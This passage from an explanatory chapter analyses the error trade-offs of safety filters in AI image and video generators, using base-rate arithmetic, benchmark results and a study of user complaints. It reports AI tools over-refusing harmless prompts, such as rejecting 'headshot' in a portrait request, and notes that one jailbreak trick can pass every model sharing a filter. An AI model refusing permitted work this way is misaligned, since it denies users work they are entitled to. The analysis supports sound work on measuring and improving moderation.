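All the blocks proposed so far rely on filters that sometimes make mistakes. Blocking a permitted picture harms the customer and the user, while missing a forbidden one may harm someone like the neighbour.

### One filter, two categories

A filter can block permitted requests (false positives) or let prohibited ones through (misses). Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false positives. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes especially strict thresholds for content involving minors, where a miss is worst.

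Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are prohibited. Its filter catches 99% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 99 prohibited requests and about 10,000 permitted ones, so about 1% of its blocks are correct. If one request in a hundred were prohibited, about 91% of the blocks made by an equally accurate filter would be correct.

| Each day | Rare category | Common category |
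|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 100 | 100,000 |
| Prohibited requests caught | 99 | 99,000 |
| Prohibited requests missed | 1 | 1,000 |
| Permitted requests blocked | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of blocks that are right | about 1% | about 91% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are prohibited, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of permitted requests that it blocks, the share of blocks that are right is

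$$p = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The filter blocks almost the same number of permitted requests in both categories. In the common category, it stops ten prohibited requests for each permitted one, which is worthwhile even if the harm is moderate. In the rare category, it blocks about 100 permitted requests for each prohibited one. Only a very serious harm can justify that, and a flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can't justify suspending or reporting anyone. For half of the blocks in the rare category to be right, the filter could wrongly block only about one permitted request in 100,000.

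### What tests of real filters found

Real filters are much less accurate than this invented one, at least on difficult tests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several image services on 1,800 harmless prompts that a language model had written to sound dangerous, along with harmful versions. One harmless prompt asked for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. Google's Imagen 3 refused every harmful sexual prompt but also 68% of the harmless ones. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 97% of the harmful prompts about violence and 86.5% of the harmless ones. Services that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

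The same model could refuse harmless prompts at very different rates depending on how people accessed it. DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, refused 18.5% of them through its developer interface and 51.7% on the ChatGPT website. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter rules for the general public. Some refusals made little sense. FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT website refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling, but accepted one for a realistic version of the same scene.

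These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. The services are also one or two generations old. But loosening the filters would make commercial models less safe, since the filters block much of the harmful output. In *UniSAFE* (2026), most of the harmless results from GPT-5 came from refusals, and the open models showed no sign of working filters.

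The chapter on slurs gives the results for hateful pictures from the October 2026 study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The study also covered four other kinds of harm. The table shows the share of harmful pictures that each moderation tool caught and, in brackets, the share of its flags that were correct.

| Kind of picture | OpenAI's moderation service | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma (Google) |
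|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or gore | 69% (93%) | 63% (94%) | 37% (59%) |
| Sexually explicit | 30% (98%) | 71% (65%) | 20% (10%) |
| Self-harm | 15% (93%) | 65% (18%) | 59% (9%) |
| Harmful stereotypes | 8% (5%) | 0% (0%) | 32% (10%) |

A better threshold would fix some of these failures. OpenAI's tool caught only 15% of the self-harm pictures, but it scored a self-harm picture higher than one without self-harm about 95% of the time, so lowering the threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three tools ranked pictures no better than chance, so no threshold would help.

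The figures in brackets would be much lower on an ordinary service. About 12% of the test pictures were sexually explicit, and Rekognition wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the others. If only one picture in a thousand were explicit, about 1% of its flags would be correct, compared with 65% in the test.

Filters can also miss kinds of harm that their makers didn't plan for. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on pictures that help someone do harm without looking shocking, such as a forged record or a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines. Given only the picture, five specialised filters caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 such pictures. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, caught 14.6% from the picture alone and 43% when also given the prompt.

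General models did better when they worked from written instructions, like the policy-reading classifiers described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy. It caught 90.8% when the researchers had it check separately for relevant content, real harm, and whether the picture would help cause that harm. It wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless pictures, but 200 is too few to show that the method is ready for a large service. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 150,000 wrongly blocked requests a day for the invented provider.

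There is less evidence on video. Ma and colleagues tested video models only with harmful requests, so their results can show misses but not false positives. The two commercial services they tested, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, have their own filters and on average made less harmful videos than the three open models. Kling's harmfulness score averaged 24.7, but it was 42.0 for sexual content and 13.2 for hate. Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average harmfulness score but also the lowest video quality, and some of its apparent safety may come from failing to make what the prompt described.

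### What users complain about

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-part University of Chicago study of what happens to a person after a refusal, which benchmarks don't show.

They first read the policies of 14 American tools that make text or images, including ChatGPT, Midjourney, Firefly and Civitai. The policies described forbidden content at length, but the rules were scattered over many pages. Twelve of the 14 made users responsible for both what they typed and what the tool produced. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, not blocked pictures. DreamStudio, an image tool, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try another prompt.

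For the second part, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums and found 1,123 relevant posts about six tools. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. Users reported that the tools generally blocked obviously malicious requests, such as those for pornography or scams, and some were grateful for this. But they also described harmless requests that failed:

- One user found that DALL-E rejected "headshot" in a request for a portrait, apparently because the word can also mean a shot to the head.
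- A request for Batman and Catwoman getting married failed, while one for two other superheroes getting married went through.
- A user whose account OpenAI had banned needed five months to get it back.
- Another user received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool.

The last case is a harm that a count of blocked requests would not include. Gao said in a University of Chicago article that technical limits and poor disclosure had hampered users' creativity and sense of agency.

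The study can't show how common these problems are, because people who post about moderation are more likely to have had trouble with it, and some may make their own requests sound more innocent than they were. The findings on appeals are stronger because they come from the companies' published policies, though the researchers collected these in late 2024 and some of the policies have probably changed since.

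Gao and colleagues recommend that companies put all their rules in one place, explain which rule a request broke and at what stage, and set out clear steps for reports and appeals. For uncertain cases, they suggest "soft moderation", such as masking the picture, showing a warning or making a milder version. They also want companies to publish their lists of banned words. That would help the person who wanted a headshot, but publishing the words banned to prevent child sexual abuse material would also let offenders see which ones to avoid.

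### When every model makes the same mistake

When one service wrongly refuses a request, the user can normally try another. Suppose three services each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests. If they use separate filters whose mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one harmless request in 8,000, but if they share a filter, all three will refuse one in 20. A cartoonist whose request the shared filter wrongly refuses could try every fine-tuned model on a provider's servers and get the same refusal each time.

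Separate filters help someone who wants a forbidden picture. If each filter misses 1% of forbidden requests and the misses are independent, trying three services raises the chance of success to about 3%, and trying several hundred makes it almost certain. With a shared filter, the chance stays at 1% however many models the person tries. The drawback is that a prompt that gets through on one model can get through on all of them, so a trick posted on a forum works everywhere until the provider fixes it, though one fix covers every model.

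A shared filter makes the most sense where failing to block an image or video would be disastrous and few people have a legitimate need for similar material. It makes the least sense for satire or reclaimed slurs, where a second opinion is valuable.

Researchers call the wide use of one decision-making system "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that if competing employers all use the same algorithm to rank applicants, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary decision by one firm may wrong nobody, but that the same decision across a whole sector can shut a person out of important opportunities. Being refused a picture usually matters less than being refused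 a job, but the argument still applies to an artist or newspaper that depends on these tools. It applies more strongly to groups that filters already misjudge, such as women with nudity filters and Black speakers with offensive-language filters.

Separate filters can still make the same mistakes, though. Zhu and colleagues tested 11 image generators from five companies, and the generators refused an average of only 2.45% of the harmful requests. Companies can miss the same harmful content if they train on similar data or copy one another's list of categories.

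They may also use the same filter. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for finding new CSAM, and that those from Thorn and Google dominate. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier on uploads, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. For other harms, OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model, described in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The model returns a score for each category, so developers can at least set different thresholds.

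A provider's choice of filter applies to all its customers, and filters differ widely in how much they flag. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared four filters on the same 7.94 million training images. The most lenient flagged 1.21% of them, or about 96,000, while the strictest flagged 12.76%, or about a million.

An update can also change that rule overnight. A user, VASANTH_JANY, complained on Google's developer forum that Veo had suddenly started rejecting an invented character as a prominent person, and blamed a filter update. This is weak evidence, because nobody confirmed the cause and the post contains an unfilled blank from a template. A provider can easily reduce the risk by rerunning a saved set of legitimate customer requests before each update to see which ones the new version would refuse.

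### Reviewers, appeals and approval

Human review is expensive, and the cost varies by category. If a reviewer takes one minute per flag, reviewing every flag in the earlier example would take about 21 people working eight-hour days for the rare category and about 227 for the common one. Full review is less necessary for the common category, because most of its blocks are correct. A provider could instead check 400 of those blocks at random each day and estimate the share that are correct to within about three percentage points.

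Misses are harder to count. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of the requests that passed would expect to find about one miss in the common category. In the rare category, there is one miss in nearly ten million requests, so the provider has to test the filter with its own test requests.

Appeals help because the user can often supply context the filter lacks, such as that the sign with a slur is for a film set. The human reviewer proposed earlier matters here. A Midjourney user in the Chicago study who appealed was told that the "AI moderator" thought the prompt probably broke the rules. The deadline matters too, because a newspaper can't use a cartoon that arrives next week. Many people will still give up without appealing, so a provider shouldn't treat a low number of appeals as proof that its filter works.

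Warnings work when the person who sees the picture is the one it might hurt. A service for adults could blur a picture of surgery and let the user decide whether to look. A warning doesn't protect the neighbour shown in a fake nude, because the person who wants the picture can click past it.

Approval for a stated purpose works by changing who is making the requests. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for nudity from the general public is prohibited, compared with one in 100,000 from a medical school whose identity the provider has checked. With the filter from the first example, about half of the blocked requests from the public would be prohibited ones, but only about 1% of those from the school. The provider has good reason to relax the nudity filter for the school while still blocking sexual images of real people.

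Approval favours established institutions, since a student or an amateur artist may have no organisation to vouch for them. Gao and colleagues suggest giving more freedom to users with a good record, which would help some of these people. It would not help new users, though, and an abuser could behave well for long enough to earn the same freedom.

Published error rates would let customers compare providers, but an average can mislead them. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 of the provider's 10 million daily requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the medical school makes 10,000 requests a day and 2,000 are wrongly blocked, it bears a fifth of the mistakes while making a thousandth of the requests. Providers should therefore publish rates for each category and each type of customer.

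Current disclosures are a start. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separately what the prompt check caught, what the image check caught, and what the two caught together. But OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, described earlier, doesn't measure how often innocent requests are blocked.

### When reviewers can't freely look at the picture

These remedies are hardest to use for CSAM. It is a rare category, so most flags may be wrong, which makes a second look especially important. But the legal limits described earlier prevent a provider from sharing a blocked picture with an appeals panel, an outside auditor or the customer whose model made it.

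Reviewers can do much of their work from text alone. If the prompt check stops a request before the model generates anything, no picture exists, and a trained reviewer can judge the text. If the output check stops a finished picture, the reviewer can start with the prompt, the user's earlier requests, and any match between an upload and a known abuse image. If someone has to see the picture, only a small specialist team with legal advice and psychological support should handle the case.

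Users should still be able to appeal an account suspension. A second reviewer can examine the same record and restore the account without showing the user the picture. Appeals over a single refused picture are less important, because a mistaken refusal usually does the user little harm and reopening the case may expose another employee to abuse material.

A warning can accompany the block but can't replace it. Approval can permit only lawful uses close to the blocked material, such as the medical school's schematic drawings, and never the material itself.

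Providers can measure and publish false positive rates using only lawful pictures. A provider can run its classifier on pictures of church cherubs, paediatric diagrams and clothed adults who look young, and report how many the classifier flags. Only an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse material could measure how much of it a classifier misses. Tech Policy Press notes that the makers of these classifiers have little incentive to publish such figures, since they have few competitors and their customers can't easily switch. However, by November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for the company's own CSAM image classifier.

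The provider can also limit how many people a flag affects, whether or not the flag is correct. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* explains that if a developer sends a separate identifier for each user, one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt the developer's access as a whole. If one user of the picture-book service asks for abuse material, the provider can suspend that user's account without shutting out the children who use the service.
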